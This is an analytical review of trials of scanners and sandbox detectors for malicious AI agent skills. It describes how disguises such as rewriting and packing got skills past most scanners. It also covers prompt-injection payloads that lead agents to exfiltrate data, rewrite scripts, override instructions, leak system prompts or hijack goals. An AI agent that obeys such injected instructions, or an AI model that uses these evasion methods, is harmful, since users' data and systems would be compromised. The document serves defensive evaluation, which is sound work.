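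For a comparison with better labels, Ji and colleagues used 622 wild skills from MalSkillBench whose payloads could run in their sandbox. Cisco's scanner flagged 98.6% of the originals, 10.1% of the rewritten versions and 9.6% of the packed ones. In a separate benchmark, it flagged 24% of packed malicious skills and 30% of packed benign ones, so its warnings no longer helped distinguish malicious skills from benign ones.

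### Whether the disguised skills still work

A disguise is useless to an attacker if it breaks the skill. Ji and colleagues checked this on SkillsBench, a set of 87 ordinary tasks that need skills, using two commercial agents. They compared the original skills with disguised versions, leaving out tasks that failed for technical reasons:

| Agent | Original | Rewritten | Packed |
|---|---|---|---|
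| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 53% | 54% | 56% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 56% |

Each figure is the share of tasks an agent completed. None of the differences from the originals was statistically detectable, and the agents took similar steps with and without the disguise.

These tasks measure whether a skill still does its advertised job, which keeps users from becoming suspicious, but not whether a malicious payload still runs. SkillDetonate provides better evidence that payloads still run, since it caught most of the disguised wild skills.

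In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that it wrote four malicious skills and used them to get past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by the marketplace skills.sh. Three of the skills took less than an hour to devise and write, using standard tricks and a quick look at the scanners' source code. Four skills are too few to establish a bypass rate, but they show that an attacker doesn't need a research tool like SkillCloak to get past these scanners.

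Ji and colleagues also tried VulMask, an earlier method that disguises malicious code as an ordinary programming mistake, but it didn't reduce the number of warnings from any of the eight scanners.

### Matching words and skipping files

The disguises exploit two weaknesses. First, a scanner's rules match the form of an attack, which is easy to change. Broader rules would catch more attacks but also flag more benign skills. Yang and colleagues cite a SkillScan-Security rule that warns of undeclared network access. It fired on 48% of malicious skills and 29% of benign ones, so blocking every skill that triggers it would block too many benign ones.

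The weakness appears even when attacks aren't deliberately disguised. OASB, one of the datasets Yang and colleagues used, describes its attacks mostly in plain English instead of code. Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of the dataset's malicious skills using rules alone and 96.8% with a language model added.

The other weakness is that scanners skip parts of the package. Yang and colleagues found 66 cases in which neither the rules nor the model in Cisco's scanner detected the payload. In 39 of them, the scanner had left the skill's instructions out of the model's input because they were too long.

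*MMSkillRisk* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put malicious instructions into the teaching images of otherwise harmless skills. They ran five scanners on 36 of these skills, and no scanner flagged more than four. The clean versions had triggered mostly the same alerts, so even those few flags may not have been real detections.

Reading the whole package would stop scanners from skipping content, but it would help little if they only match patterns, since an attacker can rewrite a payload to avoid the patterns without hiding it. A language model has a better chance of catching rewritten payloads. Ji and colleagues asked a programming agent, with no special scanning software, whether each of the 622 wild skills was malicious. It flagged 84% of the originals, 79% of the rewritten versions and 57% of the packed ones. Its detection rate fell far less than that of Cisco's scanner,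 but it also flagged 38% of packed benign skills in the separate benchmark.

### The case for scanning files

The evidence against today's scanners is strong, but weaker for the two with the highest F1 scores on MalSkillBench, Sentry's full mode and AI-Infra-Guard. Neither was among the eight scanners that Ji and colleagues attacked, so the bypass rates don't show whether these two would resist a determined attacker.

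The clearest advantages of static scanning are speed and low cost. In Yang and colleagues' tests, three of the four rule-based configurations took four seconds or less per skill, while scanners with a language model took between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes. The cheapest scanner with a language model was Cisco's with the open model Qwen3.6, at $0.0004 per skill, and the most expensive was AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4, at $0.55. Scanning 65,000 skills, roughly the size of ClawHub, would cost $26 with the former and about $36,000 with the latter. The cheaper combination also had the higher F1, 0.92 against 0.90.

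Scanners that read the whole package don't necessarily need a large model. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built for models small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. Fixed rules first collect suspicious behaviour from every part of the package. The model then works out from SKILL.md what the skill should need to do and judges the collected evidence against that. The scanner had an F1 of 0.905 on MalSkillBench and took about 27 seconds per skill. On malicious skills from real marketplaces, its F1 was 0.807. It can decode some hidden content, but it doesn't cover behaviour that appears only when the skill runs.

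Some of the mistakes are also easy to correct. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors they had found and tested it on new skills. With GPT-5.4, the average number of false alarms on 150 benign skills from MalSkillBench fell from 66 to 9, and the number of missed malicious skills fell from 11 to 6. But on a benchmark they hadn't used before, skill-vetter using Qwen3.6 missed 109 of 154 malicious skills with the old instructions and 114 with the new ones.

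Ji and colleagues suggest two further defences against packing, neither of which would stop rewriting. The agent could record a cryptographic hash of the skill's files, a short code that changes if any file changes, at the time of the scan and check it before each use. This would detect a packed skill that had restored its hidden files, or a skill that its author had altered after approval, but it would break legitimate skills that update themselves. A marketplace could also refuse skills with unreadable files in places that the scanner skips, though some legitimate skills need such files.

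Ji and colleagues conclude that static scanning should be a lightweight first filter and that a test run should decide whether to trust a skill. They developed SkillDetonate, so they have a stake in this conclusion, but their bypass rates support it for the scanners they tested. Running only the suspicious skills, as in the survey of 98,380 skills, is a sensible way to find examples of malware, but a marketplace that approved skills this way would let a well-disguised one avoid the test run. A marketplace could use scan results to reject obvious malware or to decide which skills to run first, but a clean scan shouldn't exempt a skill from the sandbox.

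## Controlled trials of detectors that run the skill

Detectors that run a skill perform much better on disguised skills than most scanners that only read the files. On undisguised skills their advantage is smaller, and in two comparisons a scanner that only reads files did better. Most of the evidence comes from three trials, each run by the team that built the detector.

### SkillDetonate on disguised skills

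Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a benchmark of skills to which researchers have added malicious instructions. After leaving out attacks that rely on deceiving a person, they had 150 malicious and 50 benign skills. They tested each skill in its original form, rewritten and packed. They also disguised the malicious skills with VulMask, which makes malicious code look like a programming mistake.

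One controlled trial compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with a programming agent that judges a skill only by reading it. This agent used the same software and model as the agent inside SkillDetonate.

| Detector | Original | Rewritten | Packed | VulMask | Benign skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 64% | 5% | 24% | 85% | 11% |
| Agent that reads the files | 55% | 52% | 79% | 38% | 14% |
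| SkillDetonate | 98% | 97% | 95% | 89% | 2% |

SkillDetonate's recall averages 96.7% over the first three forms and 94.8% with VulMask included. It hardly changes with the disguise, as the method promises.

The comparison with Cisco's scanner is somewhat unfair because Ji and colleagues tuned the rewriting against that scanner, and nobody did the same against SkillDetonate. VulMask is a more neutral test because another group designed it, and SkillDetonate leads Cisco's scanner by only about five points there.

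SkillDetonate's false-positive rate is also uncertain. It wrongly flagged 3 of 150 benign versions, but these were three versions each of only 50 skills. It flagged one of the 50 originals, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Fifty skills are too few to estimate how often it would flag a benign skill that logs in to an unlisted service with its own key.

### What the two main mechanisms contribute

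Ji and colleagues then removed parts of SkillDetonate to see how much each one mattered. Without taint tracking, recall barely changed, at 95.8%, but the detector flagged 24 of the 150 benign versions instead of 3, raising the false-positive rate from 2% to 16%.

The researchers also removed the step that gives the agent any new instructions a skill writes during the run. Recall on packed skills fell from 95% to 30%, while recall on the other two forms changed by no more than one percentage point. The step clearly works against the packing method the researchers designed themselves, but the trial didn't test packing designed to evade it.

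### SkillDetonate on skills from the wild

Ji and colleagues also tested SkillDetonate on 622 of the 703 wild skills in MalSkillBench, leaving out those whose payloads they couldn't reproduce in their sandbox. SkillDetonate flagged 87.6% of the originals, 83.8% of the rewritten versions and 90.5% of the packed ones, an average of 87.3%.

SkillDetonate did slightly better on packed skills than on the originals, although packing is supposed to make detection harder. This could be ordinary variation between runs, or the agent may be more likely to obey instructions that SkillDetonate gives it directly.

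Cisco's scanner did better on the undisguised skills, detecting 98.6% of them, and the agent that only read the files came close. Running the skills helped with the disguised ones, most of which got past Cisco's scanner. This part of the trial included no benign skills, so it doesn't provide a false-positive rate.

A marketplace that used this sandbox would still receive skills like the 81 that were excluded, and if it missed all 81, recall on the undisguised skills would be about 78%. Ji and colleagues attribute the exclusions to engineering problems and argue that their figure is therefore a lower bound on recall. A better sandbox might catch many of these skills.

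This collection is also less varied than its size suggests. When Yang and colleagues removed copies within and across several datasets, the 703 skills shrank to 193. They confirmed 148 of those as malicious and reclassified the rest as benign, risky or suspicious. If an attacker publishes the same skill a hundred times, a detector that recognises it is credited with a hundred detections instead of one. The 87% is therefore a reasonable estimate for those campaigns but a poor predictor of how well the detector would do on new ones.

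### SkillSentry on ordinary skills

*SkillSentry* reports a broader comparison, with seven scanner configurations and three benchmarks. HarmfulSkillBench contains only harmful skills, while MalSkillBench and Tencent's SkillTrustBench also contain benign ones. The table shows results on the two mixed benchmarks for SkillSentry and three of the scanners, each of which uses a language model.

| Detector | SkillTrustBench F1 | False-positive rate | MalSkillBench F1 | False-positive rate |
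|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | 96.1% | 4.2% | 96.4% | 2.3% |
| skill-vetter, in OpenClaw | 89.3% | 49.5% | 97.4% | 3.9% |
| Cisco's scanner | 88.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 38.8% |
| SkillSpector | 86.7% | 45.2% | 61.1% | 20.9% |

On HarmfulSkillBench, SkillSentry had a recall of 99.5%. The better of two skill-vetter configurations reached 89%, and none of the other five scanners exceeded 10%.

SkillSentry's clearest advantage is that it raises few false alarms. On SkillTrustBench, Cisco's scanner caught 97% of the harmful skills and SkillSentry caught 96%, but Cisco's scanner also flagged more than half of the benign ones. On MalSkillBench, however, skill-vetter, which only reads the files, did one point better than SkillSentry, a difference too small to rank them.

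The advantage on SkillTrustBench may also depend on how the researchers set up the scanners. Yang and colleagues ran skill-vetter three times on a sample of 150 malicious and 150 benign skills from the same benchmark, using the open model Qwen3.6. Its F1 averaged 96.4%, about the same as SkillSentry's. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter flagged 31% of benign skills across all their datasets. They also left out cases labeled suspicious in the benchmark, which may have made their test easier. Even so, a good file reader with a suitable model may match SkillSentry on undisguised skills.

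SkillSentry's scores also depend on the model. The figures above are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave the best overall results of any model tested. With other models, F1 fell as low as 82% on SkillTrustBench and 90% on MalSkillBench. Using one model to write the tests and a different one to judge them lowered the average score from 94% to 74%. This is a drawback because a separate judge is a common way to keep a model from approving its own mistakes.

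Some of SkillSentry's successes also depend on what a benchmark counts as harmful. Mission Control, a skill from SkillTrustBench, is described as a read-only monitoring dashboard, but its optional setup script gives every user of the computer permission to change a shared log folder. skill-vetter rated the skill normal. SkillSentry created a fake log folder, ran the script and found that the permissions changed only when the skill was enabled. This was a real contradiction that skill-vetter missed, but carelessness could explain it, as with oura-briefing.

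### SkillSentry on disguised skills

The differences are much larger on disguised skills. *SkillSentry* reports tests with four disguises: SkillCloak's rewriting, SkillCloak's packing, a method like VulMask, and POISE, which chooses where in a skill to insert a malicious instruction.

| Disguise | SkillSentry F1 | skill-vetter F1, in OpenClaw | Cisco's scanner F1, with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
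| POISE | 97.6% | 5.1% | 80.9% |
| Rewriting | 91.7% | 29.0% | 77.3% |
| Packing | 96.2% | 0% | 90.7% |
| VulMask-style | 86.4% | 0% | 35.9% |

SkillSentry averaged 92.95% across the disguises. The published comparison gives 80.07% for the strongest baselines, but that figure combines the best scanner's result for each disguise. The highest average for a single baseline was 71%, from Cisco's scanner with a model. Skill-vetter's good result on undisguised MalSkillBench skills therefore gives little assurance to a marketplace whose attackers can run skill-vetter themselves.

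SkillSentry made more mistakes in these tests than on ordinary skills. It caught every rewritten malicious skill but flagged 18% of the benign skills in the same test. It also missed 24% of the malicious skills disguised in the VulMask style. The rewriting and packing tests were small. Their percentages are consistent with 50 malicious and 50 benign skills in each test, so the 18% would be nine benign skills.

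Cisco's scanner flagged 98% in the SkillSentry trial, which is hard to reconcile with Ji and colleagues' finding that it flagged 24% of packed skills from SkillJect and 10% of packed wild skills. SkillCloak normally adapts a skill to a particular scanner. If the SkillSentry trial used the same disguised skills for every scanner, then most of the scanners, and SkillSentry itself, faced a weaker attack than a determined author could mount.

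### Test runs without a plan

The most surprising result in the SkillSentry trial concerns test runs that had no help from file analysis. SkillSentry normally reads a skill's files to decide which tasks and decoys to try. Its developers removed this and other parts in turn:

| Version | HarmfulSkillBench recall | SkillTrustBench F1 | MalSkillBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.5% | 96.1% | 96.4% |
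| File analysis only | 78% | 83.3% | 89.4% |
| Test runs only | 2% | 14.8% | 7.7% |
| No decoys | 78% | 87.0% | 84.0% |
| No comparison with runs without the skill | 76% | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| No final check for legitimate uses | 86% | 82.6% | 88.0% |

Used alone, unguided test runs raised no false alarms, but their recall was 2% on HarmfulSkillBench, 8% on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 50 harmful skills from HarmfulSkillBench and 25 harmful and 25 benign skills from each of the others. If those were the samples, the runs caught 4 of 100 harmful skills. The sample is small, but a detector with a true recall of even 20% would almost never catch so few.

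The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because the complete version was scored on the whole benchmarks and the reduced versions on a sample. The final check for legitimate uses can only clear a skill, so removing it shouldn't cause SkillSentry to miss more harmful ones. Yet recall on SkillTrustBench was 76% without the check and 96% for the complete version. The sample may have been harder than the full benchmark, or the results may have varied from run to run. Either way, some of the apparent benefit of each part has another cause.

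Some false-positive rates are based on even fewer skills. *SkillSentry* reports that removing the model that verifies effects raised the rate on MalSkillBench from 2% to 50%. The other figures in that table row are consistent with the 50% being one false alarm among two benign skills. The remaining benign skills may not have been counted because their tests were unresolved.

The ablation therefore provides firm evidence that running skills without a plan finds almost nothing in SkillSentry's environment. It also suggests that file analysis alone accounts for much of the detection performance, and that the targeted runs add roughly 7 to 13 points of F1 on the mixed benchmarks. The exact contributions of the other parts are unknown.

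### Adding a test run to a language model's judgement

Truong-Le and colleagues asked how much a recording helps a language model that already has the skill's files. They collected 700 skills, used 560 to develop their detector and choose its thresholds, and kept 140 for the final test. They gave the same group of judging models different evidence about those 140:

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 | F1 |
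|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's files | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Files and scan results | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Files and test run | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Files, scan results and test run | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Adding the test run helped mainly by cutting false alarms from 21 to 5, and it also helped catch nine more malicious skills. Adding only the scan results made the judge label far too few skills malicious. The scan rules came from general collections for finding malware and software backdoors and weren't designed for skills.

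When the scan results included the test run, the judge caught five more malicious skills and still caught every one it had caught without it. If including the test run made no difference, and each change was equally likely to go either way, all five changes would be improvements about 3% of the time. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, especially since Truong-Le and colleagues judged each skill only once.

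The judge raised the same five false alarms with and without the scan results. One was for research-lookup, which it called malware despite the low score from the skill's test run. The sandbox had not recorded an attack, so a more detailed recording wouldn't necessarily have prevented the mistake.

The labels of the benign skills are uncertain too. Of the 300 in the full collection, 200 came from a curated public list, and nobody checked them independently for malicious behaviour. The researchers removed only exact copies across the development and test sets, so closely related skills could appear in both. That would make the final test easier than one on skills from a new source.

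### How much of the improvement comes from Claude Opus

The rise in F1 from 0.70 to 0.85 may not come entirely from running the skill, because the test run also brought in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the agent in the sandbox. The main judge was Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and its assistants had only 8 billion.

Under its cautious prompt, Opus carried out instructions and also noted what it had skipped and why. These notes became part of the runtime evidence, so the judge in effect received a stronger model's security review along with the system calls and network traffic.

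This review could decide a case almost by itself. One clearly dangerous step was enough for a malicious score if Opus refused it and the detector found it in the skill's files, even if the attack never happened. Opus could often have found the same instruction by reading the files.

The study lacks a control in which Opus reads the skill without running it. The researchers could have given Opus the same files and warning, but no ability to run commands, and passed its notes to the same judge. If F1 had still risen to about 0.85, the sandbox would have added little to what Opus could find by reading, whereas an F1 near 0.70 would have meant that the improvement came from running the skill.

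Results elsewhere suggest that a model that reads skills well could account for much of the gain. Without running any skills, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had an F1 of 0.94 across the seven datasets that Yang and colleagues used. Those skills were different, so this doesn't show how Opus would have done without running them. Running a skill can also reveal code that it downloads or unpacks, but the trial doesn't establish how often detection depended on this.

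The same problem affects the comparison with Cisco's scanner, which used an 8-billion-parameter model. Both systems had the same recall, but Cisco's raised eight times as many false alarms. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could come from the models as well as the design.

### How recall can be 98% in one trial and 4% in another

SkillDetonate caught 98% of SkillJect's original malicious skills without a plan based on reading their files. SkillSentry's unguided runs caught 4 of 100 harmful skills. Both results can be correct because the trials differed in the skills, the environment and the evidence required to judge a skill malicious.

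SkillJect's attacks are instructions meant to take effect while an agent uses the skill for ordinary work, so they should trigger often. *SkillSentry* attributes its low recall in unguided runs to hidden triggers, such as a file that must exist before the payload does anything.

But hidden triggers can't be the whole explanation. SkillSentry's unguided runs also caught only about 1 of 25 malicious skills from MalSkillBench. Most of that benchmark's malicious skills had to pass a test run to be included, so most of their payloads evidently don't need a rare trigger. SkillDetonate caught 87.6% of wild skills from the same benchmark.

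The environment probably accounts for some of the difference. SkillDetonate's markers make every file on its sensitive list appear to exist, so every run includes a decoy for every listed secret. SkillSentry bases its decoys on the payload suggested by file analysis, and without that analysis it has nothing to base them on. SkillDetonate also runs skills in a real operating system with internet access, while a language model simulates part of SkillSentry's environment.

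The detectors differ even more in the evidence they require to flag a skill. SkillDetonate's rules forbid downloading and running a helper program from an unknown website, so it flags a skill that tells the agent to do this as soon as the agent complies. SkillSentry requires more, including something in the skill's files that explains the effect. If the unguided version still had this requirement, removing file analysis would have taken away evidence needed to flag the skill as well as the plan for the test.

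If the agent refuses to download the program, SkillDetonate records no violation, and SkillSentry has no completed effect to evaluate. Truong-Le and colleagues' detector can treat the refusal as strong evidence of malice, while Zhao and colleagues record it as inconclusive. The four sandboxes could produce three different results for the same skill, even when all four work as designed.

A strict standard of proof is useful when a marketplace wants to accuse an author of publishing malware. It is less useful for deciding whether to install a skill, since a cautious user would want to know about an attempted theft even if it failed. A recall figure from one sandbox doesn't apply to another with a different environment or standard of proof.

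### Costs in time, tokens and false alarms

Running a skill costs more than a simple scan, though the difference is smaller for the most thorough file scanners.

| Detector and test | Time per skill | Tokens per skill |
|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 153 seconds | 14,100 |
| SkillSentry, HarmfulSkillBench | 52 seconds | 54,800 |
| SkillSentry, MalSkillBench | 78 seconds | 98,900 |
| SkillSentry, SkillTrustBench | 119 seconds | 194,700 |
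| AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4, files only | 271 seconds | 209,000 |

AI-Infra-Guard reads files in several stages and uses more time and tokens than either detector that runs the skill. The figures for it come from Yang and colleagues. The hardware and models differed, so the times are only roughly comparable.

SkillSentry takes less time than SkillDetonate but uses about 4 to 14 times as many tokens, so token prices would matter much more to someone running SkillSentry.

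One copy of SkillDetonate would need about 115 days to test every skill in a marketplace of 65,000 once. A hundred copies would need a little over a day and about 900 million tokens in total. The cost would be substantial but manageable for a large company, since only new and changed skills would need testing afterwards. Repeating each test ten times would multiply the cost by ten.

The detector of Truong-Le and colleagues allows up to 300 seconds for the sandbox run. The judging models then take a median of 109 seconds on a cluster of eight graphics processors, compared with 320 seconds without the evidence from the scan and sandbox. This reduction may make up for some of the time spent collecting the evidence. The total time per skill is unknown because the researchers didn't keep separate times for the scan and the sandbox.

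Checking false alarms takes people's time as well. In a marketplace of 10,000 skills with 100 malicious ones, SkillDetonate would catch about 88 and wrongly flag 198 if its recall on skills in the wild and its benchmark false-positive rate both held. SkillSentry would catch 95 and wrongly flag about 230 if its MalSkillBench results held. Both would raise far fewer false alarms than the 825 expected from the detector of Truong-Le and colleagues, but most of the skills they flagged would still be harmless.

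### Two later trials

Bühler and colleagues published a much smaller trial of AgentSpy in October 2026. They chose one script-based attack from each of five categories in the Skill-Inject benchmark: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, using one OpenAI model.

The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained the instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18, which Bühler and colleagues report as a recall of 78%. This is a fair measure of its rules, which can only detect actions the agent takes. For someone deciding whether to install a skill, the more relevant figure is 14 of 25, or 56%, because a run in which the agent ignores the attack would also look clean.

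AgentSpy raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs. In the 25 runs without the malicious instruction, any malicious script remained in the skill's folder, but the agent had no instruction to start it. A good file scanner might flag such a script, and could be right to, since another task might lead an agent to run it or the skill's author might restore the instruction in an update.

In *RuntimeTickets*, Gao (2026) tested a related design, a gate that works while a skill is in use. The gate checks the recipient, content and amount of everything the skill tries to send, and blocks whatever the user's approved requirements don't allow. Across three agent frameworks, it let through no malicious skills and blocked no benign ones.

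Those perfect scores measure how well the gate controls outgoing data. It gives no verdict on a skill before installation. Gao also built the matched malicious and benign skills for the test, using a risk model based on published collections. The result shows that such a gate can enforce clear requirements against the attacks it was designed for, which is a good reason to use one alongside a test run.

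### Attacks on the sandbox, repeated runs and replication

None of the three main trials tested skills designed to defeat the detector being evaluated. The disguises in these trials changed the skill's files but kept the harmful behaviour, so the trials provide good evidence that sandboxes resist disguises aimed at file scanners. They provide almost no evidence about disguises aimed at sandboxes. An attacker with a copy of a sandbox could probe it much as SkillCloak probes scanners, looking for a file the sandbox doesn't track or a sign that the skill is being tested.

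The trials also provide little evidence about whether a second test would give the same verdict. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill once and reused the recording whenever they needed runtime evidence. This made their comparison of evidence cleaner, but they did not measure variation between runs. SkillSentry can repeat a suspicious action to confirm it, which helps prevent false alarms but does not help detect a payload that didn't trigger the first time.

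The available measurements suggest a detector's results could vary widely between runs. In the AgentSpy trial, the agent ignored the attack in 7 of 25 runs. Skill-vetter, which does not run the skill, changed its verdict on 11% of the generated MalSkillBench sample when Yang and colleagues repeated the test three times with the same model. In a detector that runs the skill, the agent may act differently each time, and the judge may also interpret the same actions differently.

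Independent replication is also missing. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners built by other people, but all of them only read files. They cite SkillDetonate and SkillSentry as detectors that run skills, but didn't test either.

Both detectors were tested on SkillJect. SkillSentry's average F1 on SkillJect and Skill-Inject was 86%, with a false-positive rate of 4%. SkillDetonate's results on the three forms of SkillJect work out to an F1 of 98%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because SkillSentry's includes a second benchmark and three-quarters of the skills in SkillDetonate's test were malicious, which raises F1.

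All three main trials also used skills from MalSkillBench, so they are less independent than if each had used its own collection. The benchmark favours detectors that run skills, because it includes only generated attacks that passed a sandbox test. An outside group could learn more by running every detector several times on the same new skills. SkillSentry's code is public, which would help. Truong-Le and colleagues have published their evaluation data but provide their scanner only on request.

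## What test runs miss, and why

SkillDetonate missed about 13% of the wild skills in its trial, averaged over the original and disguised versions. Most of these misses happened because the payload never ran. Other payloads run but make no revealing system calls, or cause harm only after the test or in combination with another skill. Many of these failures involve prompt injection, where the payload's effect depends on what a language model does with a piece of text.

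### Instructions that the agent ignores

Ji and colleagues sorted the wild skills that SkillDetonate missed by cause:

- In most cases, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out.
- In others, the payload needed something the sandbox lacked, such as a working server, an API key or an account.
- In a few, the test reached its 15-minute limit.

They argue that none of these is a flaw in SkillDetonate's design, because it reliably records and judges whatever the agent does. This is useful to developers, since better detection rules wouldn't have caught these skills. It matters less to someone deciding whether to install a skill. SkillDetonate returns only "malicious" or "safe", so a skill whose payload the agent ignored gets the same "safe" verdict as a harmless one.

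*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* reports a more extreme result. Its sandbox confirmed harm in only 6 of 78 malicious skills, and in none of the 19 that relied on prompt injection. But a skill entered the sandbox only if a marketplace scanner such as VirusTotal or ClawScan had also flagged it. Those two had flagged only 3 of the 19, so most of the prompt injections probably never ran. The main tests also used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much older than the models in current agents.

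### How the choice of agent affects the verdict

If the agent in the sandbox ignores a malicious instruction, as it should on a user's computer, the skill can pass the test even though it would harm users of a more compliant agent.

*Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents differ in this respect. The researchers added instructions to the SKILL.md of ordinary skills, telling the agent to rewrite the skill's scripts so that they do harm. The published scripts are harmless, so a scan of the code finds nothing. The researchers tried 12 kinds of harm with five models. The table shows how often the attack worked for some of these harms with two of the models, each tested on 50 skills.

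| Harm | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading a program from a server | 0% | 42% |
| Sending private data to a server | 0% | 20% |
| Using the processor for the attacker's work | 4% | 64% |
| Deleting local files | 46% | 32% |
| Slowing the computer's responses | 82% | 80% |
| Average of all 12 | 19% | 44% |

A tester who used only Sonnet would have seen no downloads, even though the same attack worked on GPT-5 for 42% of the skills. Some of the difference may come from the agent software, because Sonnet ran in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenHands, an open-source programming agent.

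The success rates also include attacks that a test run might not record. Chen and colleagues used a separate program to run each rewritten script, trying several ways of starting it, and counted the attack as successful if the harm occurred. In these cases the agent had written working malicious code, but a trace would show the harm only if the agent then ran that code.

No single model is the most revealing to test with. Sonnet resisted downloads better than GPT-5 but deleted files more often. Model size is also a poor guide. The attack worked 19% of the time on a small Qwen model and 42% on a larger one, perhaps because the larger model followed multi-step instructions better. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse for attacks spread over several skills, which worked 97% of the time on GPT-5.4 Mini and 81% on the full GPT-5.4.

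### Making the payload more likely to run

Of the remedies Ji and colleagues propose, training an agent to follow every branch would most directly address the largest group of misses. But such an agent could also cause harm that the skill never called for, and nobody has yet shown how many of the missed skills it would catch.

Repeated runs are easier to arrange. When Chen and colleagues had the agent run each malicious skill several times, the share of skills that succeeded at least once kept rising with the number of runs. Repetition helps when an agent follows an instruction only some of the time, but not when it reliably declines. Sonnet didn't write working download code for any of the 50 skills, so repeating the test with Sonnet would probably reveal few of them. A single run with GPT-5 would probably reveal many. Varying the model is therefore likely to be more useful than varying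 the wording of the task, though a new task can help if the payload applies only to certain requests.

A tester can also count the instructions an agent skips out of caution as evidence against a skill, as Truong-Le and colleagues do. This works only if the agent recognises the instruction as dangerous and reports it. A careful agent that reports what it refuses would pair well with a compliant agent that tries everything, but running both would cost roughly twice as much.

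As a more specific defence against skills that rewrite their own scripts, Chen and colleagues made the skill's folder read-only and blocked the agent from copying the code elsewhere. This cut the attack's average success rate from 42% to zero on one model, and 300 benign skills still completed their tasks. Telling the agent not to modify skills only reduced the rate to 21%. The test of the read-only defence used the original attack, not one adapted to get round it. An attacker might still have the agent write a new script in another folder instead of editing or copying an existing one.

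This defence prevents harm during use, but the same research suggests that a sandbox tester could also compare each script before and after a run and treat any difference as a warning, even if the altered code never ran. Only one of the 300 benign skills changed its code during a run, because the agent was working around a programming mistake. SkillDetonate would need to add this check, because its integrity policy lets a skill write in its own folder. The agent in the benign runs used a small model, however, and a more capable one might repair faulty scripts more often and cause more false alarms.

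### Missing servers, accounts and time

A payload that can't reach its server or find the right account often stops without a noticeable error. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* describes a test of browser-use, a skill whose main program was missing from the sandbox. All ten tasks still reported success. A tester who relied on those reports would have counted the failed runs as clean.

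A failed attempt can still leave good evidence. The same study tested a skill called update, which claims to check for new versions of other skills. During a routine version check, the agent tried to install an unrelated trading program. The installation failed because the agent lacked administrator rights, but the log recorded the attempt. The installation could have succeeded on a computer that grants those rights without a password.

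Fake accounts and services would help a test run catch some of the payloads that depend on the environment. They help when a payload only needs somewhere to send data, because almost any reply will do, but much less when it must first fetch instructions from the attacker's server. If that server is offline, the tester can imitate the connection but doesn't know what the attacker would have sent.

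Timeouts are the simplest to deal with. Only a small share of the missed skills reached the time limit, so a tester could rerun those with more time. A test that times out should at least not return "safe".

### Fifteen harmful behaviours

Some payloads work fully during the test but leave nothing suspicious in the system calls. The taxonomy in MalSkillBench, the collection by Guo and colleagues, lists 15 harmful behaviours and helps show which payloads these are. The first nine in the table act on the computer, and a skill can cause them through code or through instructions to the agent. The last six act on the agent's reasoning, so they need instructions. The last column shows how often the sandbox test confirmed a generated attack written purely as instructions.

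| Behaviour | What the payload does | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Sends files to an outside server | 83% |
| Credential theft | Steals passwords or keys | 89% |
| Remote code execution | Downloads code and runs it once | 85% |
| Malware delivery | Installs and runs a malicious program | 86% |
| Persistence | Arranges for code to run again later | 96% |
| Reverse shell | Gives the attacker a command line on the computer | 85% |
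| Ransomware | Encrypts files and demands payment | 79% |
| Resource abuse | Uses the computer for work such as mining cryptocurrency | 93% |
| Privilege escalation | Gains rights that the user didn't grant | 98% |
| Role hijack | Gives the agent a different identity | 82% |
| Safety bypass | Tells the agent to ignore its safety rules | 76% |
| Instruction override | Cancels the agent's earlier instructions | 63% |
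| System prompt leak | Makes the agent reveal its hidden instructions | 70% |
| Goal hijacking | Secretly redirects the task | 69% |
| Content manipulation | Puts biased or false content in the answer | 69% |

The test confirmed 94.5% of the attacks in code, 91.9% of those split between code and instructions, and 75.8% of those in instructions alone. For code, it made little difference where in the skill the payload was. For instructions, it made a large difference:

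| Form of the injected instructions | Confirmed |
|---|---|
| The whole skill is built around the attack | 89.7% |
| A few malicious sentences in an ordinary skill | 74.3% |
| Text hidden from a human reader | 62.5% |

Hiding an instruction from people apparently also makes the agent less likely to act on it. An attacker who conceals a payload therefore gives up some reliability, which helps users slightly but makes the payload harder to catch in a single run.

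The verifier also counts refusals, so these figures are not attack success rates. They don't estimate recall either, because the verifier was given the expected signs in advance and failed skills could be revised. A detector checking an unfamiliar skill would have neither advantage and would probably do worse.

### Evidence in the agent's answer

Monitoring system calls doesn't reveal a payload that changes only the agent's answer. For example, a skill for comparing laptops might tell the agent always to rank one manufacturer first. The agent would read SKILL.md, contact its model provider and print a recommendation, making the same system calls as it would for an honest comparison. The same applies if a skill changes the agent's role, its goal or its interpretation of the safety rules without having it do anything else on the computer. The evidence is in the text of the answer, so a person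 or a language model has to judge it.

Guo and colleagues report that their judging model had a median confidence of 0.97 in the prompt injections it accepted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the verifier's threshold of 0.7 had already removed most of the doubtful cases and because confidence doesn't measure accuracy. The human review of accepted skills is better evidence, since 100 of the 300 skills it covered were prompt injections.

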